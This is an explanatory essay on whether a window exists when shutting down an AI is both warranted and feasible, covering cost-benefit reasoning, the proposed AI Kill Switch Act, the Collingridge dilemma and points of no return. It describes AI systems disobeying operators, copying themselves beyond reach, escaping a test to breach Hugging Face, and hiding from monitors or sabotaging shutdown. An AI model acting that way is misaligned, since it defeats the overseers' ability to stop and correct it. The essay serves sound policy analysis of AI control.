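# Is there a window when shutting down an AI is both warranted and still feasible?

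## What does it mean to shut down an AI, and what is the window?

Shutting down an AI means stopping it from running. People usually present this as a safeguard that lets a system's owners or a government switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. At first, though, the system may do too little harm to justify losing its services. By the time the harm is clear, the system may have spread too far for anyone to stop it, or too many people may be ready to defend it. The window is the period in between, if there is one, when a shutdown is both warranted and feasible. Both of those words need exact definitions, and so does "an AI", because it can refer to several things that stop in different ways.

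### Models, copies and agents

The systems at issue are general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers make by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how a network of simple processing units goes through an enormous body of text, images and other data. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training leaves the developer with a file containing the weights, stored as numbers.

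The file does nothing until someone runs it to get an answer, which is called inference and also takes chips. The weights can be copied like any other file. A developer with many customers loads the same weights onto machines in many data centres and sends each request to whichever machine is free. Because the copies are identical, the service can continue if one data centre is lost. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, but that when a company sells access over the internet, the weights never leave its servers. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these "open-weight" models afterwards.

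A model only produces output. An AI agent is a model joined to a program that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and carries out the requests in its output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machinery, relies heavily on this distinction. When a model is told to send an email, it outputs a request, and the email goes out only if the program with access to the account sends it. The program is ordinary software, so its operator can halt it by ordinary means, such as cancelling a password, whatever the model outputs.

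A hypothetical case helps keep these parts distinct. A group of hospitals pays a developer for access to a large model and uses it to schedule beds, operating theatres and nurses' shifts. A program on the hospitals' own server passes requests and answers between the model and the booking system. After working well for some months, the agent starts cancelling appointments that staff have told it to leave alone, and when they restore the appointments, it cancels them again.

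No single plug would stop everything. Hospital staff could cut the power to their own server, but the model would go on answering everyone else's requests from data centres hundreds of miles away. The developer could stop the model, but the cancellations already sent to patients would stand. Engineers have good reasons for building systems this way. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that software engineers treat any "single point of failure" as a devastating criticism of a design, and plan for somebody pulling out the power supply. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted AI with a factory, telling Hall that one big switch there stops all the machines. Operators can intervene at levels running from the model's output down to the electricity supply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between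 stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of, and this distinction applies at every level. By the middle of the week, the process in the hospitals includes patients who have stayed at home and surgeons who have made other plans.

### Four things one might switch off

The smallest target is one running agent. The hospitals' management can order this, and their IT staff can carry it out by stopping the program or cancelling its access to the booking system. Commercial products for this already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The EU's AI Act also leaves the decision with management. Perez notes that an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to consider that the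 system presents a risk, and that no public authority has the power to suspend the system in its place.

If hospitals elsewhere report the same behaviour, the deployed model has to be shut down in all its copies and for all its customers. The hospitals cannot do that, but the developer can, on the orders of its own managers or of a government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so its staff withdrew both models from everyone, within hours by Rozenshtein's account. Customers kept their access to all its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

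That order was an export-control measure. Perez found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill that Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to stop inference, cut off users or shut a system down after a serious incident.

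A developer's whole range is everything it runs, including older versions and the unreleased models that its own staff use. The "full shutdown" in California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, which amounts to one family of models. Shutting down the whole range would make sense if the fault lay in something the models share, such as a training method that leads all of them to disregard instructions as the hospitals' model does. The developer's leadership could order this, and a government with the legal power could do so model by model. The developer's engineers would have to carry out the order, together with any cloud company whose machines they rent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that outsiders see little of the systems AI companies use internally,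 so they would struggle to check the result. The US House of Representatives bill would have the developer confirm that it had obeyed and the government verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

The largest target is all frontier development, meaning the building of the most capable models at every company and in every country. No single body could order that, so governments would have to agree on it and each enforce it on the developers, data centres and chip suppliers in its territory. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an "off-switch" means acquiring the capability to stop, which is different from stopping, and that the world does not yet have that capability (testimony on openparliament.ca). A halt to development also would not shut down existing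 models, so the hospitals' agent could keep cancelling appointments during a worldwide ban on training.

### Pauses, recalls and deletions

A shutdown can be temporary or permanent. A pause stops the activity but keeps everything in place for a restart, and it may stop only some of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused the internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, where, Perez reports, development continued.

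A recall withdraws a model from its users, while the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic used the word "recalling" when it objected to the June order, and it was able to reverse the recall. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block the bypass that had alarmed the government. Routine retirement also leaves the weights intact. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the company's promise to preserve model weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make its past models publicly available again one day.

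Permanent deletion means destroying every copy of the weights. The only way to undo it is to train a model again, and if a copy may have leaked, nobody can be sure the deletion is complete. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the US House of Representatives bill would require a developer under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and the system's operating data. But if the weights are kept, a danger that a pause or recall has stopped can start again.

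### Warranted, feasible, and the time between

A shutdown is warranted when the evidence available at the time justifies it, after accounting for the harm the shutdown itself would cause. If the hospitals later learn that a corrupted database caused the cancellations and that the agent was working properly, the shutdown could still have been warranted on the evidence they had. Lawmakers have begun to address the harm from shutdowns in their bills. S.B. 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the US House of Representatives bill would have the regulator consider the same question.

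A shutdown is feasible when it is likely to succeed if somebody orders it now, given the technical, legal and political means at hand.

People who say "we can't turn it off" may mean either that a shutdown isn't warranted or that it isn't feasible. Suppose the hospitals dismissed their human schedulers a year ago, so stopping the agent would mean a week without operations. The managers may say they can't stop it, even though a technician could do it in minutes. They mean that stopping it would do too much harm, which is a claim about whether a shutdown is warranted. If the agent had copied its program and passwords to machines that nobody could trace, the managers would be literally unable to shut it down. The two problems need different remedies. Retraining schedulers or keeping an older system ready to take over would reduce the harm from a shutdown, but would do nothing about the copies.

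The line between whether a shutdown is warranted and whether it is feasible blurs when people depend on the system. *Can't we just unplug it?* argues that this dependence makes removing the system both less desirable and harder, because whoever stands to lose has a reason to resist. Serious harm to these people weakens the case for a shutdown, and it can also make one less feasible if patients' groups or ministers are able to block the order. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown brings competitive and operational costs. That reluctance alone doesn't make a shutdown infeasible, since the company could still carry it out.

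The window opens when shutting down an AI becomes warranted and closes when it stops being feasible. It can close earlier if a shutdown would do so much harm that it is no longer warranted. If a shutdown stops being feasible before it becomes warranted, there is no window, and some writers expect this to happen with very capable AI.

Three delays use up part of the window before anyone can act. One is detection lag, the time between when sufficient evidence appears and when somebody notices it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, Axios reports.

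Decision lag is the time it takes to settle on a shutdown once someone has noticed. OpenAI has set itself a limit here: staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Execution lag is the time between the order and the moment the system stops. It counts because feasibility is a judgement on the means at hand when the order goes out, and those means may fail before the work is done. What remains is the usable window:

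usable window = (F − W) − (detection lag + decision lag + execution lag)

Suppose the hospitals' logs contain enough evidence to warrant stopping the agent at nine on Monday morning, and the agent finishes copying itself to outside machines at nine on Thursday morning. The window is 72 hours long. A ward manager spots the pattern after 48 hours, the board takes another 12 to agree to a shutdown, and the IT staff need four more to cut every connection, so they finish with eight hours to spare. If the ward manager had spotted the pattern 12 hours later, they would have finished four hours after the window closed.

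Whether the window is open depends on what is being shut down. On Monday it is open for the agent. The developer could withdraw the underlying model within hours, but one hospital group's logs hardly justify taking the service away from every other customer, so that shutdown is feasible but unwarranted. A month later, with fifty hospitals reporting the same thing, it may well be warranted. But if thieves have taken the weights by then, withdrawing the model will no longer stop it from running.

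A larger shutdown is sometimes easier than a smaller one. Once the agent's program is running on machines that nobody can find, the hospitals can't stop it, but the developer may be able to, since the program still has to send its requests to the developer's servers. The developer loses that ability once the program can call another company's model or a stolen copy of the same one. No report from a hospital, however alarming, could open a window today for shutting down frontier development everywhere, because nobody has built the means to carry out the order.

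*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out the simple case for an off-switch, which assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Each assumption may hold at one time and fail at another, so the answer depends on the order of events. For a given target, there is a window if a shutdown becomes warranted before it stops being feasible. People can act in that window only if it is longer than the three lags combined.

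## When is shutting down an AI justified?

The window opens when a shutdown becomes warranted, so its length depends partly on how much evidence people demand before they act. Cost-benefit analysis offers a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe if it runs on, H the loss in that catastrophe, F the chance that a shutdown attempted now would prevent it, and C the cost of the attempt. A shutdown is warranted when

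F × p × H > C

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses, meaning losses multiplied by their probability. People who leave the system running expect to lose p × H. People who attempt a shutdown lose C whether or not it works, and they still face the original danger if it fails, so they expect to lose C + (1 − F) × p × H. Attempting a shutdown is better when this sum is smaller than p × H, which simplifies to the rule above.

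### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster that would cost 50 years of national output, and engineers give a shutdown an 80% chance of working. Then F × p × H is 0.8 × 0.005 × 50 = 0.2, so the attempt is worth 0.2 years of national output, or about 73 days. Whether that justifies a shutdown depends on how much the country would lose without the model. The table gives C and F × p × H in years of national output.

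| Situation | F | F × p × H | C | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people depend on the model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Much of the economy depends on it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Few depend on it, but copies have spread | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | No |

When few people depend on the model, a shutdown is justified because the country gives up 18 days' output to avoid an expected loss of 73. Once much of the economy depends on it, the output lost in a shutdown rises to about 110 days (C = 0.30). The model is no safer than before, and the engineers are just as able to stop it, but even a shutdown that was certain to work would now fail the test, because p × H is only 0.25. Dependence can therefore make a shutdown unjustified while it is still feasible. Better shutdown equipment wouldn't change this, but a fallback system that made up five-sixths of the loss would, because it would bring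 C back down to 0.05.

If copies of the AI have spread, an attempt to shut it down will probably fail. The attempt would lose 18 days' output, which is as low as the loss ever was, but its expected saving is only nine days' output, so it isn't justified. With these values of p, H and C, a shutdown needs at least a 20% chance of working to be worth attempting.

### Who supplies the numbers?

The answer depends heavily on p, the chance of catastrophe. If p is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, F × p × H falls to 0.04 and even the cheap shutdown is no longer warranted. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. Waiting may bring better evidence, but Nitzberg told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

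The developer usually knows the most about the system, but it also has money at stake. That interest doesn't always lower its estimate of p. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach shows how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Public opinion is a poor substitute for the developer's estimate. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites polling in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. That result concerns AI in general, with no time limit, whereas p concerns one system and the harm that stopping it now would prevent.

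A different difficulty is that H has no agreed value when the harm is human extinction. A country could survive the loss of 50 years' output, enormous as that is, so any value chosen for extinction would be far higher. If H were 5,000 years of output, to take an illustrative figure, even the expensive shutdown, with C at 0.3, would be warranted once p passed 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000. It is hard to see how anyone could rule out a risk that small for any advanced AI, so under the rule a shutdown would be warranted almost regardless of the evidence.

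Leaving extinction out isn't satisfactory either, since some supporters of shutdown powers fear it most. It is more workable to count extinction but require that p rest on evidence about the particular system. Anyone who counts the loss to future generations in H should also count in C what those generations would lose by going without AI. That loss could be very large for a permanent ban but is probably small for a pause of a few weeks.

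C is the easiest term to understate because it includes more than lost output. A shutdown also forgoes future benefits, such as a drug that researchers would have found with the model's help. Losing eighteen days' output may fall hardest on certain people, such as patients whose hospital can't schedule their operations, even if the loss seems bearable when spread over a whole country. An order that turns out to be a false alarm may also make officials slower to act next time and businesses reluctant to rely on any model that a government can withdraw overnight.

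The harm a shutdown does also depends on how much is switched off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts cutting the power to one chip with cutting it to a whole data centre. Broader measures may do more collateral damage, and the guide suggests looking for the least disruptive one that will halt the incident. If blocking a single customer's account would remove most of the danger, the test should weigh the extra harm of a full shutdown against only the danger that would remain after the block.

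F is the chance of preventing the catastrophe, not just of stopping the machine. If a rival's model would soon do the same damage, F may be low even though the developer can take its own model offline in minutes. F also depends on the legal means available. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. The rule also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the danger unchanged, but an attempt that alerted the system or destroyed evidence of what it was doing could leave people worse off.

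### Harm, behaviour and capability

Officials can't continually recalculate p, so laws and company policies rely on triggers, events that permit or require someone to act. A trigger can be harm the system has done, an observed behaviour, or a measured capability.

Harm that has already happened is the hardest evidence to dispute. But a shutdown cannot undo it, so past harm helps justify one only as evidence of future harm. Relying on past harm works tolerably well for products with frequent, small failures, such as cars with faulty brakes, because early accidents warn of later ones, but it works badly when the first serious failure might be catastrophic.

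A trigger based on behaviour can give earlier warning. The hospitals' agent would set it off when it first cancelled an appointment that staff had told it to leave alone, perhaps before any patient came to harm. But the same behaviour can have an innocent cause, such as a corrupted database. The trigger also works only if someone is monitoring the system, and it will miss a system that behaves well only while it is being watched.

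A capability trigger can fire before the public uses a model. OpenAI, for example, paused work on Astra over the model's possible hacking ability. Governments have taken some steps towards the testing this requires. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to join a voluntary benchmarking process for hacking abilities, with access to models up to 30 days before wider release, according to a CNBC report that Representative Ted Lieu's office reposted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But capability tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave, since a model that can find a hole in a bank's software could help the bank fix it or help a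 thief exploit it.

Evidence of a model's capabilities tends to arrive while F is high and C is low, because the developer still holds the only copies and few customers depend on the model. But this evidence leaves p very uncertain. By the time harm has made p clearer, the model may have many users, and C will have risen.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act has one harm trigger, several behaviour triggers and no capability trigger. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors cited the breach, but the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the breach public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security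 Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

The US House of Representatives bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Providers that serve only personal, academic or non-commercial users are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

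Read literally, the revenue condition would exclude a model during the calendar year of its release, because the model earned nothing the year before. During those months, the newest and most capable model is least familiar and usually easiest to withdraw. A court might read "such technology" more broadly, or the Secretary might close this gap by rule. The definition also excludes models that a company uses only internally and, Lieu told CNBC, open-weight models.

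The Secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four "covered incidents":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
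- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The examples of lost control include an AI disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. None of the examples counts if it happens during "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws) or "other structured testing".

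Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. If the hospitals' agent ran on a covered model, it would probably qualify under loss of control even if nobody was hurt, because it was disobeying its operator in a high-stakes setting. The $100 million threshold is also low compared with the cost of a shutdown, since even the cheap one in the worked example would cost $1.5 trillion. Damage of $100 million couldn't justify withdrawing a widely used model unless it also pointed to much worse harm to come.

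After an incident, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

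A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just met the revenue condition would take in about $1.4 million a day from the model, so the higher fine would be ruinous. But a company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would receive more than the maximum fine each day, so it could afford to keep the model running, at least until the Attorney General went to court.

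The provision on backup systems bears directly on C. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme that includes slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary could still decide not to require backups. Neither backups nor the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure comes up again in the section on emergency orders, which ties the response to the gravity of the incident and leaves out the cost of the shutdown. A Secretary could therefore follow the text exactly and still order a shutdown that fails the cost-benefit test.

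### Could an order come early enough?

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Supporters often describe a broader power. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses "credible risk" only in the graduated scheme that the Secretary must consider when writing rules for companies, and that scheme gives the Secretary no power to issue an emergency order.

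The sponsors' press release presents the bill as addressing both the June order that took two Claude models offline and the July breach. But the June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. That report was evidence of what the model could do if someone misused it. No system had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had reported deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires.

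The July breach is a less clear case. It began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and Broadband Breakfast notes both facts alongside the bill's exclusions. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents left theirs when they entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, and settling the dispute could take longer than the breach did.

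The Secretary might learn late about even a clear incident, since companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. In the hospital example, the whole window lasted 72 hours. A victim or an intelligence agency could alert the Secretary sooner, but the bill doesn't depend on either.

The choice of incidents causes a deeper problem. If a system subverts its shutdown mechanism or gains access to its own weights, p rises, but F probably falls at the same time. Suppose p rises from 0.5% to 5% and F falls from 0.8 to 0.1, with H still at 50. F × p × H is then 0.25, well above the cheap shutdown's cost of 0.05. The attempt is warranted but has a 90% chance of failing, so an order that had to wait for the incident would come after the window for a feasible shutdown had closed.

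The bill would do more good earlier on, by requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down whether or not anything had gone wrong. This would raise F in advance, and a company could use the same controls on its own initiative, on whatever evidence it found sufficient. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that such controls depend on companies deciding beforehand how they will respond. The emergency power would then be useful mainly when a company hesitated or refused and the system was not yet beyond its reach.

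### Who should hold the power?

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 is clearest about who has authority, since it names the Secretary and the officials to consult. Its scope is less clear, because the power to "shut down such technology" may or may not extend to the developer's internal copies or other models built from the same weights. On when a shutdown is justified, the bill lists incidents but sets no standard for weighing the danger against the downsides of a shutdown, and its definition of lost control is broad enough to cover some ordinary software faults.

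Lieu (2026) had answered complaints of this kind in *AI is already too powerful*, two months before their article appeared. He argues that because there was no proper procedure, Washington had to improvise the June order using a trade law and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. He describes the bill's response as graduated, with a shutdown as the last resort, and compares it with the government's existing powers to recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars.

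This is a good argument for having a procedure, but a weaker one for the procedure in the bill. The bill calls for proportionate action but doesn't require the Secretary to try a milder measure first. The comparison with recalls is also limited, because a driver can usually keep using a recalled car until a garage repairs it, whereas everyone who relies on a model loses it at once when it is shut down.

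A government could also abuse the power by using a shutdown order, or the threat of one, to punish a company that had criticised it or to favour a competitor, while claiming to act for safety. Whoever gives the order would also estimate p, which is easy to exaggerate. A central switch might also attract attackers. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, claiming in its title that the switch would cause doomsday. Much of this risk arises as soon as the power exists, even if nobody uses it, so it should count in the decision to create the power as well as in each decision to use it.

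The bill includes some safeguards. The Secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, consult two other officials and report to Congress, and the company could challenge an order in court. But an order would have no expiry date, the first appeal would go to the official who issued it, and freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submitted.

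Rejecting the bill would not remove the danger, because the government has already used export controls to the same effect. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint about that episode, which is that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. H.R. 9917 would provide a framework for one route, but an official who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still use export controls.

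The protection against abuse also conflicts with the need for speed. If Congress replaced "has occurred" with "poses a credible risk", an order could come while a shutdown was still likely to work. But a court can check whether an incident took place much more easily than it can check an official's estimate of p.

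## Why might the justification come after the ability is gone?

Proof that a technology is dangerous often comes after people have lost most of their power to control it. David Collingridge described this pattern, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge thought both are seldom true at once. While a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change (the information problem). Once the effects are plain, so much has been built around it that "control has become costly and slow" (the power problem). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would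 have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now that everyone can see these problems, it is hard to make those changes.

Collingridge's main explanation for the power problem was that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes other obstacles he identified. Competitors pursue the same approach instead of looking for alternatives. Experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Large projects with long lead times are slow and expensive to correct. He also described a trap in energy planning. Planners who fear a shortage build extra supply, consumers get used to having it, and the new demand seems to prove the planners right. A company that builds data centres for the demand it expects,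 and then puts AI into every product to use the capacity, could create dependence in the same way.

He thought control was still possible. He expected attempts at better prediction to fail, so he looked for ways to make later correction easier. He thought people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo easily, and should keep several options open so that nobody relies on a single technology. For the hospitals with the scheduling agent, this would mean keeping a second scheduling system working from the first day, before anyone had a reason to distrust the agent.

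Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. Flexibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to buy. A planner in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution couldn't have budgeted for monitoring it. The objection is weaker against a fallback system, because a fallback is useful whatever goes wrong with the agent. The hospitals can estimate what a week without scheduling would cost them even if they don't know how the agent might fail.

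Croy also denies that every technology is either too new to understand or too old to change. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. If knowledge gradually grows as control gradually declines, there may be a window for shutdown in which people have enough of both.

History gives this view some support. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson compared the dilemma with about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, and found the tension real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators did well when a new product caused harm by a familiar route, such as exhaust fumes. They also did well when engineers could build precautions into the system, as in civil aviation and nuclear power, and when the danger came from research rather than from products already in use.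 Regulation often started late, for example when millions of polluting cars were already on the road, but it caught up.

Catching up works only if the damage is slow and reversible, a proviso Parson makes about sudden collapses in nature. Parson also finds that risks are harder to manage when their causes are newly identified, or when the technology is a diffuse and poorly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions. Shen (2026) adds that AI worsens the dilemma because developers revise it rapidly, its inner workings are opaque, and the same system spreads across many sectors. The EU has already run into the information problem. According to Leicht's *A Moving Target*, the drafters of its AI Act first focused mainly on deployed systems, then had to add rules for general-purpose models at the last minute because the technology had changed.

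### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Collingridge expected late control to be expensive and slow, but with AI it might be impossible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, made this case in a short post, *The date of AI Takeover* (2020). He argued that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should worry less about the day an AI takes control than about the day they can no longer do much about that risk. He called that day the point of no return and thought it might come years before any AI held visible power.

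Kokotajlo gave three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will soon build and release their own. Its developer could switch it off in minutes, but that would prevent nothing.
- Weaker AIs have spread through the economy and are improving faster than safety research. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
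- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has left public debate so divided that governments will never take the risk seriously. A shutdown could be feasible and warranted, and still nobody would order it.

In each of these examples, people lose the ability to prevent the catastrophe while the machines are still easy to stop, so no AI has to disable its off-switch.

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to some means of intervening. The last moment to catch a falling ball with a net, for example, depends on how strong the net is. The commenter also expected influence over AI to decline gradually, through many separate causes, with no single day marking the loss. Kokotajlo had already written in the post that influence "might not disappear all on one day" and that the loss might have begun years earlier. He replied that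 he meant the time when most of people's remaining influence disappears.

The commenter is right about the net, so anyone who claims that a window has closed should specify the target and the method. There is no date for "the point of no return for AI", but there may be one for when a developer can no longer stop a particular model by withdrawing it, such as the night that thieves copy the weights. Gradual loss is easier to deal with than it looks, because the cost-benefit rule sets a minimum chance of success for a shutdown to be worth attempting. In the worked example with few dependent users, that minimum was 20%. If the chance of success fell from 80% to zero over three years, the window would close on the day it dropped below 20%, even if nothing dramatic happened that day.

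Political influence seems to decline in steps. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage lists options he believes were lost in 2025, including timely and strong regulation. He blames industry lobbying for weakening California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and notes the rise of campaign groups that exist to stop such laws.

But lost political will, unlike stolen weights, can be recovered. *AI timelines and points of no return* distinguishes a "hard" point, after which AI can prevent people from turning it off, from a "soft" one, after which people could still turn it off but lack the political will. The post predicts that the soft point will come first and be about as hard to reverse. A commenter asked how the soft point could be a point of no return when political will rises and falls. The author replied that governments could become so captive that they had no independent will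 left. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that governments are unwilling to act now. In June 2026, the US government forced two models offline because of a single report about a bypass. Kokotajlo himself evidently thinks people still have influence, since Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes him promoting a policy plan for delaying superintelligence.

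### The argument in premises

Collingridge's dilemma and Kokotajlo's point of no return suggest an argument that people will have good reason to shut down a dangerous AI only when they no longer can:

1. The more capable an AI is, the more dangerous it is.
2. The more capable it is, the more people depend on it.
3. The more capable it is, the greater its defensive power, meaning whatever protects it from shutdown, including its own abilities and the people and states that want it running.
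4. Convincing evidence of the danger appears only at high capability.
5. Therefore, a shutdown becomes warranted only after it has stopped being feasible.

Shutting down an AI is warranted when F × p × H > C, where F is the chance that the shutdown works, p is the probability that the AI causes serious harm if left running, H is the size of that harm, and C is the harm the shutdown itself would cause. As the AI becomes more dangerous, p × H rises. As people depend on it more, C rises, and as it becomes better able to defend itself, F falls. Because p has to be based on what people know at the time, it rises later if the evidence arrives late.

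The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose testers give every AI a capability score. In one possible world, the evidence of danger becomes convincing at a score of 100, and a shutdown stops being feasible at 400. In another, a shutdown stops being feasible at 100, and the evidence becomes convincing at 400. Both worlds fit the premises that danger, dependence and defensive power rise with capability, and that the evidence appears only once capability is fairly high. But only the first world has a window when a shutdown is both warranted and feasible.

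So the argument also needs the premise that the evidence becomes convincing at a higher level of capability than the one at which a shutdown stops being feasible. Showing that everything grows together, or even that danger grows faster than control, doesn't establish this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap may widen for some time while existing safeguards remain more than adequate, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

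### A model with two thresholds

A little arithmetic shows how the order of the thresholds and the speed of progress work together. Suppose that capability doubles every D months. Let Kw be the level at which a shutdown becomes warranted and Kf the level at which it becomes infeasible. (For simplicity, Kf also covers the case where dependence makes a shutdown too costly to be warranted.)

If capability starts at K0, it stands at K0 × 2^(t/D) after t months. It therefore reaches Kw after D × log2(Kw/K0) months and Kf after D × log2(Kf/K0) months. The window is the difference between these two times, and K0 cancels out:

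window = D × log2(Kf/Kw)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two thresholds. If Kw is 100 and Kf is 400, capability has to double twice, so the window lasts 24 months if D is 12 months and six months if D is three. The usable window is what remains after subtracting the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. The table uses a combined lag of nine months, which might be realistic if a government had to act against a developer's whole range of models. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either threshold.

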